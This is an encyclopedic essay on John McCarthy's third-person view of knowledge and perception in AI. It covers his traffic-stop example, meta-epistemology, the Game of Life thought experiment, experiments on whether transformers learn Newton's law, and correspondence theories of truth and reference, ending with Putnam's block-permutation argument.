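# How does it know? The third-person view of knowledge and perception in artificial intelligence

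## McCarthy's proposal and the traffic stop

The third-person view of knowledge is a position in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI). It treats what an agent knows and perceives as facts about that agent in its surroundings, which an observer can study much as he would study its weight or speed. An agent is any person, robot or program that takes in information and acts. The first-person view starts with what the thinker can be sure of and the question "How do I know?" In *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, the American computer scientist John McCarthy (2006) stated the third-person view in four sentences and connected it to a story about a traffic stop.

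A policeman stops a car and gives the driver a ticket for reckless driving. The driver had passed a BMW before reaching the top of a hill. The policeman explains that if another car had come over the hill at that moment, there would have been a head-on collision. No other car came, so his explanation is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if something had been different. He uses it to support a conclusion about what actually happened, that the driving was reckless.

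McCarthy then gives the driver some excuses. The driver might claim that he would have seen an oncoming car's headlights reflected on a barn at the top of the hill, to which the policeman replies, "Tell that to the judge." He might tell the judge that once he had started to pass, he couldn't drop back because someone was right behind him. The driver can't sensibly ask the policeman what kind of car he had in mind, because the oncoming car is hypothetical and has no particular make.

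McCarthy had already used the sentence about the hill in *What has AI in Common with Philosophy?* (1996), without the policeman, as an example of a useful counterfactual. A driver who believes it may change his habits without having to experience a crash. The 2006 version adds the policeman, which raises the question of what each man knows about the other.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, AI officially started in 1956 at a summer conference at Dartmouth College, and McCarthy was one of the ten people who attended. Three years later, in *Programs with Common Sense*, he proposed a program that would hold ordinary statements in a formal language and draw immediate conclusions from them. The language would most likely be a part of the predicate calculus, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". This proposal began what he later called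 logical AI. *Concepts of Logical AI* (McCarthy, 2000) defines it as representing an agent's world, its goals and its current situation by sentences in logic. The agent decides what to do by inferring that some action is appropriate to its goals.

Under this plan, a robot policeman would store one sentence about the BMW, another about the car that passed it and a third about the hill, along with general sentences about what happens when two cars meet in one lane. From these it would infer that a ticket is warranted. Some of its inferences would have to be nonmonotonic, meaning that it might withdraw a default conclusion after learning more facts. The standard example is assuming that a bird can fly until one learns that it is a penguin. McCarthy knew of another approach to AI, studying and imitating the human nervous system, and allowed that it "may also work". Today's neural networks are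 closer to that approach than to his.

### The entry and its date

McCarthy lists seventeen philosophical presuppositions of logical AI, followed by five that he regards as scientific. He calls the philosophical list "somewhat dogmatic" because he states his contentions there without arguing for them in detail. The third-person point of view is the fifth entry and builds on the first four. In those, he assumes that the world exists independently of humans and robots, that a robot's beliefs are true when they match the world, that its terms can refer to things in the world, rightly or wrongly, and that what comes through the sensors is distinct from the reality behind it. Given these assumptions, one can look at a robot and the world around it and ask how the robot gets to know about its surroundings.

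In this short entry, McCarthy writes that the people who build AI systems ask "How does it (or he) know?" and "What does it perceive?" instead of asking the same questions about themselves. He adds that this is compatible with correspondence theories of truth and reference, which two earlier entries cover. He then extends the view from how designers look at robots to how they want robots "to reason about the knowledge of people and other robots". In the last sentence he introduces the traffic stop, in which the driver and the policeman each reason about the other's knowledge. He does not say what either of them knows, or what either concludes about the other.

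This wording comes from a draft dated 13 April 2006. McCarthy wrote the article for a handbook on the philosophy of information, published in 2008. *Information Is What Information Does*, by the handbook's editors, Adriaans and van Benthem, introduces his chapter as one about representation, context and common sense reasoning that also poses challenges to philosophers. It does not mention the third-person view separately. The view was a small item in a long list, and it isn't clear when McCarthy added it. It is not among the nine philosophical attitudes that he thought AI required in 1996. His list of December 1999, *Philosophical and Scientific Presuppositions of Logical AI*, already has many of the 2006 entries, some almost word for word, so the entry on the third-person view may also date from then. The driver and the policeman seem to have been added later, because the 1999 entries on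 the objective world and on science make their points without them.

### Three claims in one entry

McCarthy makes three claims in those lines, one about method, one about representation and one about dealings with others. He doesn't separate them, but a person could accept one and doubt the rest.

The claim about method is that designers should study a machine's knowledge from outside, by looking at the machine, its surroundings and how the two interact. McCarthy had long worked this way. In an earlier lecture, *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that the part of AI that deals with knowledge should find out what kinds of facts are available "to an observer with given opportunities to observe", and how a computer's memory can represent them. A researcher can study what that observer could learn from its position without being the observer or first settling what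 he himself can be certain of.

The claim about representation applies the same outlook to the machine's own picture of the world, which should include knowers, such as a person who saw the BMW or a robot that has no camera at the back. In 1996 McCarthy wrote that the program must have built into it a concept of what knowledge is and how one obtains it. The 2006 entry mentions only people and other robots, not the machine itself. Elsewhere in the article, though, McCarthy wants a robot to believe that the world exists independently of it, and he suggests that a temperature controller might gain from knowing that it is one controller among others. If it learned over the internet that another system adjusts to snow on the roof, it might change its own program to do the same. A machine can reason like that only if it represents itself as one more thing of a certain kind.

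The remaining claim is a social one, that the machine should use the same description for people and for other machines. The entry treats the two alike without comment ("it (or he)"), and the traffic stop example is meant to hold even if the driver or the police officer is a robot, since each still has to work out what the other saw.

McCarthy's examples show that designers can take an outside view of what a machine knows even when the machine has no representation of any knower. The builders of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could say a good deal about what it had information on. The program's own language could not express the thought that it was a chess program and looked at many more irrelevant moves than a human does, and its designers saw no need for that. In the Grand Challenge, a desert race for self-driving vehicles run by the American defence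 research agency DARPA, none of the programs knew that it was one of 20 competitors, by McCarthy's count. The referees made vehicles pause so that they never saw each other. McCarthy thought that a contest in which one vehicle may pass another, as the driver in his story was doing, might require some awareness of "other minds".

### The designer stance

McCarthy calls the attitude behind the claim about method the designer stance. In his view, philosophers have generally asked what knowledge and belief are, whereas a designer asks what knowledge and beliefs a computer system needs to behave intelligently, and how to build them in.

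The name invites confusion with the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several stances that one can take towards a thing. A thermostat will do to tell them apart. From Dennett's physical stance it is a strip of metal that bends as it cools and closes a circuit. From his design stance it is a device for keeping a room at a set temperature, and one expects it to do what its makers meant it to do. From his intentional stance it believes that the room is too cold and wants it warmer, and one expects it to act accordingly. All of these take a thing that already exists and try to make sense of it. The designer stance concerns a thing that somebody still has to make: what must a heating controller be able to believe if it is to heat this building well? (In 1996 McCarthy had described Dennett's design stance differently, as understanding a system through its composition out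 of parts. His 2006 description, in terms of what the thing is designed or has evolved to do, is closer to Dennett's own usage.)

Anyone who asks "How does it know?" is treating the machine as something that can know, and so has taken something like the intentional stance. The designer then asks how it *would* know with different sensors or a different program.

### Belief, knowledge and ascription

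Unlike knowledge, a belief may be false. Nobody knows that the road was clear if it wasn't. McCarthy illustrates the difference with a temperature control system for a whole building. Its designers want it to know the temperatures of particular rooms, the state of the valves and who is in which room. But it will sometimes be wrong about these things, so he recommends that both the designers and the system regard its information as beliefs.

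Ordinary language has several constructions with "know", and an observer needs at least three of them. Knowing *that* takes a complete statement, as when the policeman knows that the driver passed a BMW. Knowing *whether* takes a question with two answers. An agent knows whether a statement *p* is true if it knows that *p* or knows that not-*p*. This form suits an outside observer particularly well because he can use it without knowing the answer. For example, the policeman walking up to the car may be quite sure that the driver knows whether there is a licence in his wallet, even though the policeman doesn't know whether there is one.

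Knowing *what* is more awkward, because it depends on how the thing is described. In an example McCarthy gave in 1996, somebody who wants to know Vladimir's telephone number is told that it is "Vladimir's wife's husband's telephone number". The reply is true but doesn't help, because he needs a number he can dial. An observer who reports on someone else's knowledge can easily slip in a description of his own. McCarthy says that the astronomer Kepler did not know that the number of planets is composite, that is, a product of smaller whole numbers. Yet Kepler did know that nine, which was the number of planets in April 2006, is composite. To keep the two reports apart, McCarthy's notation has separate terms for a thing and for a concept of the thing. The first report is about the concept "number of planets", and the second is about a standard concept of nine.

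McCarthy does not address a problem with this example. Kepler counted six planets, and six is also composite, so he presumably believed, correctly, that the number of planets is composite. McCarthy's first report is true only if a true belief based on a wrong count is not knowledge. Most people would agree that it is not, so knowledge requires more than true belief.

Ascription is an observer's statement that an agent knows, believes or perceives something. McCarthy calls it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure or its past or future behaviour, or helps them repair or improve it. He doubts that ascription is ever logically necessary, even with humans. It is most straightforward for machines whose structure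 is known, such as thermostats, but most useful for things whose structure is largely unknown.

McCarthy's smallest example is again the thermostat. In one passage of the article it has two possible beliefs (too hot and too cold), and in another it has a third, "okay". It doesn't believe that it is a thermostat or that it has beliefs. McCarthy grants that one can explain its behaviour without ascribing beliefs to it. He includes it to give the theory a simple starting point, just as mathematicians include 1 among the numbers. A rock, which has no beliefs, corresponds to 0. Some philosophers objected that only a system with a large set of mental qualities can have beliefs. McCarthy takes mental qualities one at a time, so a machine may have a few beliefs and no other mental qualities.

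The claim about method does not explain why it is better to start from the outside of a machine than from the certainty of one's own experience, or what makes an ascription correct. A machine that describes knowers will need more than the word "know". Open questions include what makes its belief a belief about one car and not another, how much of the road its sensors show it, when a true belief counts as knowledge, and what it learns when it finds out that the driver in question is itself. Researchers can partly test the social claim by giving people and programs the same tests of what others see and know. The account of the traffic stop still has to cover what the policeman knew about a car that never came, what the driver knew when he pulled out, and how much of this either could have worked out about the other.

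## Starting from outside the knower

In the *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes looked for a secure basis for knowledge by setting aside everything he could doubt. His senses had misled him before, he might be dreaming, and a powerful demon might be feeding him false experiences. But he could not doubt that he was thinking, and therefore that he existed. From there he argued that there is a God who would not deceive him, and only then that physical things exist.

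Bertrand Russell attempted something similar in *Our Knowledge of the External World* (1914), relying on logic instead of God. He started from sense data, such as the patch of colour someone sees when looking at a table, and proposed to treat the table as the whole collection of appearances it presents from different places. Nobody ever sees most of these appearances. Russell needed them, as well as the appearances other people see, and in an essay of the same year he admitted that he was inferring both.

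According to Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, most theory of knowledge since Descartes begins with one's own sensations and thoughts, moves on to the external world if it can, and reaches other minds last. That order is awkward for a traffic policeman, because it leaves what the driver saw until last. Davidson rejects this order because he thinks that all thought requires a concept of objective truth, which only creatures that communicate with each other can have, so knowledge of other minds can't come last. McCarthy also rejects the order, but his objection is about method and doesn't depend on a theory of what thought requires.

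### The question for Searle

McCarthy was due to debate the philosopher John Searle on 4 September 1984. In *Notes for 1984 Sept 4 discussion with John Searle* (McCarthy, 1984), dated 1 September, he asks whether the theory of knowledge should take the first-person or the third-person point of view, and whether its question is "How do I know?" or "How does he (it) know?" He attributes the first-person view to Searle and takes the third-person view himself. During an earlier panel discussion, Searle had "accused" him of holding a third-person view, and McCarthy had happily agreed.

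Searle was less happy with the question. Through Len Talmy, who was handling the arrangements, he replied that he wasn't sure the two of them held opposing views. He asked for a discussion instead of a debate, with a wider title that took in the philosophy of mind, and he thought McCarthy's definition of the issue should go. So the sharp choice is McCarthy's formulation alone, and nothing in the file confirms that the discussion went ahead. (Searle's better-known claim, that conscious experience exists only from a first-person point of view, is about what minds are.)

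McCarthy admitted in the notes that he didn't know much history of philosophy and might be misreading Descartes. He had no quarrel with pure reason as such. He objected to the rule that a thinker should begin with hardly any assumptions, or better still with none, and work up to everything else from there. His case against it is spread over several short papers and drafts from 1977 to 1988. Put together, it goes like this:

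- There is a world whose properties don't depend on the program that is learning about it.
- What an agent in that world can learn depends on the world, on the agent's chances to observe and act, and on its methods. The methods include its language, its prior knowledge and its rules for adopting beliefs.
- A researcher can describe the world, the chances and the methods as objects, and study how they are related.
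- In doing this he may use any knowledge he has.
- So he can find out how an agent comes to know things without first proving that he knows anything himself.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, McCarthy (1988) calls the assumption of an independent world an epistemological commitment and doesn't claim to have proved it. He takes the same view of the decision to study how knowledge improves instead of starting from a blank slate.

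What an agent can learn depends on its situation, and an outsider can sometimes say exactly how. *A Programme for Meta-Epistemology* (McCarthy, 1981) cites E. F. Moore's 1956 result that an experimenter may be able to answer either of two questions about a machine but not both. A simple example is a box containing two hidden bits, each 0 or 1. Button A lights a lamp if the first bit is 1, and button B lights it if the second bit is 1. Either button then erases both bits. Someone with only the buttons can learn either bit but not both. The person who set the bits knows both, and can also prove that no sequence of presses would reveal them both. It therefore makes sense, at least in the case of the box, to speak of unknowable facts, which philosophers have doubted.

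Describing an agent's beliefs from outside is harder than describing its buttons, because someone has to decide which internal states are beliefs and what their content is. *A proposal for meta-epistemology* (McCarthy, 1982) defines an epistemological system as a set of interacting automata (simple machines that change state by fixed rules), a language for making statements about them, and functions that translate the states of certain automata into sentences of that language. A problem arises if these functions are too loosely constrained, because they could then assign any meaning to any object, such as translating the specks in a lump of granite into a chemistry textbook.

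McCarthy replies with an argument from cryptography. The rule for reading chemistry into granite would be extremely long, and if a short rule does produce sensible sentences, a second such rule is very unlikely to exist. His evidence is the puzzle-page cipher that replaces each letter with another. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ such ciphers, yet he says that even 30 characters have a unique solution. A rough calculation supports this claim. If English carries about 1.5 bits per letter, a random string of 30 letters has at most about one chance in 200 of turning into English under any of these ciphers. For 60 letters, the chance is below one in 10³⁰. His argument makes far-fetched translations easy to dismiss, but it doesn't decide between two short rules that differ only slightly.

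### The model of metamathematics

McCarthy's precedent for using any available knowledge came from the history of mathematics. In the early twentieth century, mathematicians argued about which principles were obvious enough to build on. The intuitionists, led by L. E. J. Brouwer, would not assume that every statement about an infinite collection is either true or false, so they rejected many classical proofs. Then, as McCarthy puts it in the notes for Searle, "metamathematics happened". Kurt Gödel, Alfred Tarski and Gerhard Gentzen treated whole theories as mathematical objects and studied them with mathematical methods. In time, mathematicians came to use whatever methods were convenient, so they could use classical reasoning to study what an intuitionist can prove.

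One of the results he cites concerns classical arithmetic and its intuitionist version. Adding double negations in the right places in any classical proof turns every line into something an intuitionist can prove. A contradiction in classical arithmetic would therefore produce one in intuitionist arithmetic, so the classical version is no riskier. The proof removed one reason for the dispute between the two schools without anyone having to decide which was right.

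McCarthy wanted results like this about knowledge. His *Meta-Epistemology in Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence* (1988) defines meta-epistemology as the study of how the structure of a world containing a knowledge-seeker is related to what that seeker can know about it. He hoped for theorems showing that, in a world with a given structure, a seeker with a given language, prior beliefs and rules for adopting new ones will come to accept fact A but never fact B. Alston, in *Meta-Ethics and Meta-Epistemology*, uses the word differently, for the study of concepts such as knowledge, certainty and justification.

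The researchers who set up such a system also make its world, so they know all the facts and can say definitely whether the program has found them. In 1981 McCarthy also proposed a way to separate whether a program can learn a fact from how hard the search is. An imaginary Socratic tutor suggests observations, experiments and conjectures, and the program accepts or rejects each one by its own rules, not on the tutor's authority. If some tutor could lead the program to a fact, its rules are adequate for learning that fact, however long the program would have taken to find it alone.

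McCarthy made little progress on the subject. In the 1988 draft he explains that he had been waiting to publish until he had a theorem. He still had none, but was going ahead in the hope that others would solve the problems he had found too difficult.

### The charge of circularity

McCarthy's researcher uses his own knowledge of the world to explain how an agent gets knowledge of the world. If the question was whether anyone has such knowledge, he has assumed the answer. McCarthy half concedes this in the 1982 proposal. He says that scientists, AI researchers and the man in the street all work with a "naive realist" outlook, and that the same people find it naive when they think about the foundations of their knowledge. He still proposes to base the study of knowledge on this outlook.

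W. V. Quine had defended this move in "Epistemology Naturalized" (1969). Russell's successors, above all Rudolf Carnap, had tried to define talk of physical things in terms of sense experience, and Quine thought the attempt had failed for good. He proposed to study knowledge as part of psychology instead, by asking how people get from the stimulation of their senses to a theory of the world. Using a science to explain scientific knowledge is circular, but that would be a fault only if the aim were still to derive science from something more secure, and Quine had given up that aim. He also thought that sceptics rely on science when they appeal to illusions. For example, we know that a straight stick looks bent in water only because we trust other observations of the stick.

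Barry Stroud replied in *The Significance of Philosophical Scepticism* (1984) that this works only for other people. I can compare someone else's beliefs with his surroundings because I can see both. The policeman can check whether the driver is right about having a licence in his wallet by asking to see it. But if I am also a subject of the kind Quine describes, with a theory that goes far beyond the evidence of my senses, the same doubt applies to the theory I used to check the others. I can't compare all my beliefs with the world without relying on some of them.

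McCarthy's version has a defence against the charge of circularity that Quine's lacks. He treats the world as a parameter, so his theorems would be conditional. One could prove that a certain seeker would learn certain things in a certain world without knowing what our own world is like. One of these worlds could be run by Descartes's demon, and in it a seeker with excellent methods would learn almost nothing true. But a seeker couldn't use the theorems to work out which of the worlds it was in, which was Stroud's question.

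Metamathematics has the same limit, because a mathematician who vouches for one theory relies on another. Gödel proved that a consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Gentzen proved that arithmetic is consistent, but he needed a principle of induction that arithmetic can't prove.

The third-person study of knowledge therefore doesn't refute the sceptic. Someone who wanted a refutation can fairly say that McCarthy has changed the subject. This matters less to a designer, who already believed in roads and cars when he decided to build a robot that drives, and who needs to know which sensors and rules will let it find out about them. McCarthy gives the example of a robot that plans trips by air. It has to know what travel agents know about airline schedules, but whether the agents can be absolutely certain of this matters very little to building the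 robot.

### A physicist made of Life cells

McCarthy's main example of a world with a seeker in it is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It is played on an endless square grid, where each cell is either on or off and has eight neighbours. At every tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two keeps its state, and any other cell will be off. For example, if three cells in a horizontal row are on and all others are off, the two end cells each have one neighbour on and go off. The middle cell has two and stays on, and the cells directly above and below it each have three and come on. The row is now vertical, and at the next tick it becomes horizontal again.

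Suitable patterns on this grid can form a computer that runs any program, and even one that copies itself. A computer could therefore be made entirely of Life cells, including its sensors and motors. In his 1977 lecture, McCarthy asks what the program of such a computer could find out about the physics of its world.

McCarthy compared two ways of writing the program. A realist program looks for facts about a world that exists independently of it. After enough experiments, it might conclude that the world's fundamental physics is Life. An empiricist program builds only theories that connect its sense data with its actions. If it was clever enough, it would conclude that its experiences are best organised *as if* there were a Life grid, with events in one region that match its own thoughts. McCarthy thought that the two results were equivalent, but that the empiricist's was more complicated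 and less certain.

The statement that the program's experiences are as if there were a Life grid is more complicated than the statement that there is one, since it contains the whole realist theory and adds a clause about experience. But it is doubtful that it is also "less certain". If there is a Life grid, then the program's experiences are as if there were one, but the reverse doesn't follow, so the statement about experience should be at least as probable as the statement that the grid exists.

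The word "best" partly supports McCarthy's point, because the best way to organise the program's experiences may leave out the grid. Suppose the program's sensor registers only gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally across the grid, and one arrives every thirty ticks. The tidiest way to organise those experiences is "a signal every thirty ticks", whether or not there is a grid. A program designed only to organise its experiences can stop there, while a realist program still has to look for what is sending the gliders.

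The realist takes a risk of its own by calling its physics "fundamental". Most Life grids that people have run were patterns in the memory of an ordinary computer. A realist program on one of those grids would be wrong to think that nothing lay beneath the cells, while the empiricist would have said nothing false. If the computer worked properly, no experiment would show the realist's mistake, and only someone outside the grid could notice it.

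The difficulty of the discovery depends on what the program assumes. If it assumes a grid on which each cell's next state depends on its own present state and those of its eight neighbours, there are 512 local patterns and so 2⁵¹² possible rules. If it also assumes that the number of "on" neighbours matters, not their positions, there are 18 cases and 262,144 possible rules, one of which is Life. A program that lacks the idea of a grid has neither set of rules to choose from. McCarthy suspected that someone might prove a negative theorem about programs whose language defines every term by how it is measured. Such a program might be unable even to state the hypothesis that its physics is Life. He did not know how to take the example further.

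McCarthy drew a moral from this, that a knowledge-seeker should be free to guess at things it cannot test yet. Molière made fun of a doctor who explains that a sleeping potion works because it contains a "dormitive virtue". McCarthy defends the doctor up to a point. The doctor was wrong to claim certainty, but if the power to cause sleep went with some substance that one could boil off and condense, his phrase would be the beginning of a useful theory, even if nobody ever isolated the substance. For close to a century, many scientists treated atoms in much the same way, using them to explain things without believing in them.

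### Orbits without gravity

Researchers have since run experiments close to the kind McCarthy wanted, with neural networks as the knowledge-seekers. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated solar systems in which the planets obey Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict where the planets would be next. The model had 109 million parameters and trained on 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system, totalling 20 billion tokens. The positions were accurate to about 2 million kilometres, roughly one seventieth of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The model's predictions for solar systems it had not seen had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

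Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very well, from the geometry of ellipses. Isaac Newton found the law of force behind them, which also applies to much else. To find out which of the two the network resembled, Vafa and colleagues gave it small new tasks and looked at how it filled the gaps between the examples. They call this an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others. They made 100 small datasets in which the right answer was always a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A learner that already sorted orbits by these quantities would have used them to generalise. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

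They then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is one of the masses. When the search used predictions from a comparison learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

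That comparison is somewhat unfair to the network. A planet's acceleration depends on its distance from the sun and on the sun's mass, while its own mass almost cancels out. The simulation also left out the pull of the planets on each other. The positions therefore contained very little information about each planet's mass, so even Newton couldn't have worked out the full force on an unfamiliar planet from them. But he could have worked out how the force varies with distance, and three of the five formulas don't include distance.

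Vafa and colleagues found something similar with Othello, a board game in which each move places a tile. Networks trained on records of games chose a legal move at least about 90% of the time. The researchers then tested whether the networks gave the same answer on new tasks for two games that had reached the same board. The transformer scored 0.703 out of 1, against 0.708 for a transformer not trained on any games. A network trained to reconstruct the board often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. It had recovered as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move, like the program that needed only a signal every thirty ticks.

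McCarthy assumed that a clever enough empiricist would reach a theory equivalent to the realist's. The orbit network suggests that a learner can become an almost perfect predictor without reaching either theory. The network was a limited learner, though, since it could only observe and never experiment. We can also infer little from it about today's large language models, whose training text includes statements of Newton's law.

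*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the reason for the failure was unclear, then takes up the question. One clue is a 2023 result, cited by Vafa and colleagues, in which Lemos and others recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data. They used a different kind of network and built Newton's laws of motion into it. McCarthy had proposed comparing learners in roughly this way in 1981. A strict empiricist program would consider only hypotheses about its own senses and movements. A program in the spirit of Immanuel Kant would start with certain ideas built in, and a third program could guess at any law it could state in set theory. McCarthy wrote that if Kant was right, the program would have to start with those ideas because it could not guess them. The network with more built in did better in the orbit experiments, but this is weak evidence for Kant because the two networks also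 differed in other ways.

### Reasons the knower can't give

Laurence BonJour objects that outside accounts of knowledge leave out the knower's own reasons. His target is reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979). According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer knows nothing about the process. This suits McCarthy's approach, because an observer can measure how often a process produces true beliefs.

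In a 1980 paper, BonJour imagined a man called Norman who is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain matters. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance or his having it. One day his clairvoyance causes him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour says that Norman is still being irrational, because as far as he can tell, he has no reason for the belief. BonJour was defending internalism, the view that whatever justifies a belief must be available to the person who holds it.

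Goldman's 1979 paper had already suggested a reply. It held that a belief from a reliable process is still unjustified if the believer had another reliable process available that would have made him give it up. In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), Goldman applied a similar idea to Norman. He argued that if Norman were clairvoyant, he would have noticed by now that odd beliefs kept coming to him and proving true. Norman remembers nothing of the sort, so he ought to conclude that he has no such power and drop the belief. BonJour had specified that Norman has no evidence either way, but Goldman doubted that anyone could be in that position.

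The reply makes Norman's justification depend partly on what he remembers. This concedes something to the internalist, but it does not undermine McCarthy's method, because what Norman remembers is also a fact about Norman. An observer can ask what reasons are available to a knower as well as how reliable its senses are, so the method leaves the choice between BonJour and Goldman open.

A designer can build both views into robots and compare them. One robot accepts every reading from its camera, which is very good. Another accepts a reading only if it has a record of the camera being right in similar conditions. While the lens is clean, the first robot does just as well as the second and wastes less time. When the lens fogs up, the second robot can detect that the camera's readings no longer match those of its other sensors, and can stop relying on the camera. This is a good practical reason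 to build some of what BonJour asks for into a machine that has to work outdoors.

The robot can't have all of it, because it also needs some way of checking the record, and sooner or later it has to rely on a part that it hasn't checked. McCarthy ended his notes for Searle by remarking that when a causal system evolves intelligence, no law of nature or mathematics requires that the intelligence be able to discover every fact about the system. The reliability of its own memory may be one fact that a robot can't establish for itself, although an engineer with the right test equipment could.

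## Truth and reference as correspondence

An engineer who tests a robot's memory compares what the robot has stored with what actually happened. This test applies the correspondence theory of truth, the view that a belief or sentence is true when it matches how the world is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of the term. In the narrow sense, it is the view that truth is correspondence to a fact, which Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore defended early in the twentieth century. In the broad sense, it is any view that truth consists in some relation to reality. McCarthy doesn't explain what a fact is or how a sentence matches one, and the broad sense is enough for his purposes.

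Russell contrasted correspondence with the coherence theory. According to the encyclopedia article *Correspondence Theory of Truth*, beliefs are truer on that theory the more coherent they are as a system. This works badly for a robot policeman. Suppose a car is doing 75 mph, and the robot believes that it is doing 20, that 20 is under the limit and that the driver deserves no ticket. These beliefs are perfectly coherent. A coherence theorist can reply that they conflict with the radar reading and with what everyone else on the road believes, and that truth depends on coherence with this larger system. The designer then gets the right verdict, but only by using beliefs the robot doesn't have.

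Deflationary theories are harder to tell apart from McCarthy's position. Deflationists hold that saying it is true that the car is doing 75 is just another way of saying that the car is doing 75, so a theory of truth has no deeper relation to describe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth*, these theories are now the main challenge to correspondence. A deflationist can debug the robot as well as McCarthy can, because the robot believes that the car is doing 20 when it isn't, so something needs fixing. But this argument starts from an English report of the robot's belief. Somebody must already have worked out that a certain number in its memory is this car's speed in miles per hour, and the designer needs an account of reference to do that.

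### A speed, a cow and a block

The correspondence theory of reference is the view that a term or mental structure can stand for a particular thing in the world, and can do so rightly or wrongly. McCarthy expects it to be more elaborate than the theory of truth. A sentence has only two values, true and false, but a term could stand for any object.

He illustrates the two theories with two faults in a robot policeman. The robot needs debugging if it thinks a car is going 20 mph when the car is going 75, or if its visual memory highlights a cow when it should have highlighted a particular car. In the first case, the robot has a false belief about the right object. In the second, the speed may be accurate, but the robot has attached it to the wrong thing.

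A designer has to check both that the robot's beliefs are true and that they refer to the right things. Suppose the robot highlights the wrong car, and this car also happens to be doing 75. The belief "that car is doing 75" is then true of the highlighted car, so a test that only counted true beliefs would miss the error, and the robot would still give the ticket to the wrong driver.

McCarthy's simplest check on reference is to tell a robot to pick up block B3 and see whether it picks up that block. One success doesn't prove much, because "B3" in the robot's memory might stand for whichever block is nearest the arm. Moving the blocks around and repeating the order would rule this out. The check only works for things an arm can reach, but McCarthy also wants robots to refer to plans and to the electronic structure of the helium atom. For these he relies on axioms, which partly describe such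 things and in some cases connect terms to objects through observations.

Reference doesn't have to be exact, either. McCarthy points out that people definitely climbed Mount Everest in 1953, even though it isn't definite which rock and ice constitute Mount Everest. He treats truth similarly. Designers try to make a robot's beliefs as accurate as possible, but not usually as detailed as possible, so a robot that stores 74.6 mph as 75 doesn't need debugging.

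### Comparing a belief with the world

McCarthy says only that the third-person view is "compatible" with correspondence theories of truth and reference. Correspondence is a relation between two things, and an outside observer can describe both of them. McCarthy had made a similar point in *The correspondence theory is right for robots* (1983), an unfinished draft about a robot servant. He wrote that designers need their own view of the robot's internal state, in addition to the view of the world they give the robot. With descriptions of both the internal state and the world, a designer can compare "the stored speed is 20" with "the car is doing 75".

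In the draft, McCarthy offers the word "pseudo-know" to readers who wouldn't accept that a robot knows anything. He then asks whether true sentences in a part of the robot's memory marked BELIEFS should count as pseudo-known. He also complains that philosophers attacked his views without proposing what to put in the robot's database instead, or what it should mean.

The correspondence theory of truth and the third-person view of knowledge are compatible, but neither entails the other. Descartes held that truth is the conformity of thought with its object, yet he started from what he himself could be certain of. A deflationist can study a robot's knowledge from outside without believing in any general relation of correspondence. The correspondence theory also doesn't entail that the world is independent of minds, as McCarthy assumes it is. Kirkham (1998), in *The common essence of correspondence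 theories*, points out that one can take truth to be correspondence with facts and also hold that the facts depend on minds, as J. M. E. McTaggart did.

An old objection to correspondence is that nobody can step outside his own beliefs to compare them with the world. When the engineer checks the robot's belief that the car is doing 20, he compares it with his own belief that the car is doing 75, which he got from a radar gun. This is correct, but it concerns how he finds out that the robot's belief is false. The car's speed makes it false. If the radar gun is faulty and the car is doing 20, the robot was right, and the engineer is about to alter a robot that was working correctly. Someone who identifies truth with agreement among the available beliefs has trouble describing this mistake.

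The engineer can check the radar gun's reading by timing the car between two posts 440 feet apart. The car takes 4 seconds at 75 mph and 15 seconds at 20 mph. If the stopwatch and the radar gun agree, he has used their coherence as evidence that the reading corresponds to the car's actual speed. This does not resolve Stroud's doubt, which was about all of the engineer's beliefs at once.

### Exchanging two blocks

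In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that getting the truth value of every sentence in a language right doesn't settle what any of its words refer to. An example with two blocks shows how the argument works.

A red block stands on a table with a green block on top of it. The robot calls the red block B3 and the green one B4, and it has the predicates "red" and "on". If we swap the names, so that "B3" refers to the green block and "B4" to the red one, "B3 is red" becomes false unless the predicates change too. We can redefine "red" to apply to a block when the other block, its *partner*, is red, and "on" to hold between two blocks when the partner of the first is on the partner of the second.

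| Sentence | Usual reading | Exchanged reading | Value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3 is red | The red block is red | The green block's partner is red | True |
| B4 is red | The green block is red | The red block's partner is red | False |
| B4 is on B3 | The green block is on the red block | The red block's partner is on the green block's partner | True |
| B3 is on B4 | The red block is on the green block | The green block's partner is on the red block's partner | False |

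The method works for any number of objects. Let *h* be a rearrangement that sends each object to exactly one object, with none left out. Let each name that referred to *x* now refer to *h*(*x*), and let each predicate that applied to *x* now apply to *h*(*x*). A name's new referent then satisfies the reinterpreted predicate exactly when its old referent satisfied the original one, so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. The truth values of sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" depend only on those of their parts, so they stay the same too. "Every block" and "some block" still range over the same blocks, and sentences with these phrases also keep their truth values.

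Putnam went further, with an example in which "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. He chose the new readings so that "A cat is on a mat" would be true in the same possible circumstances as before. So specifying when each sentence *would* be true doesn't settle what its words refer to.

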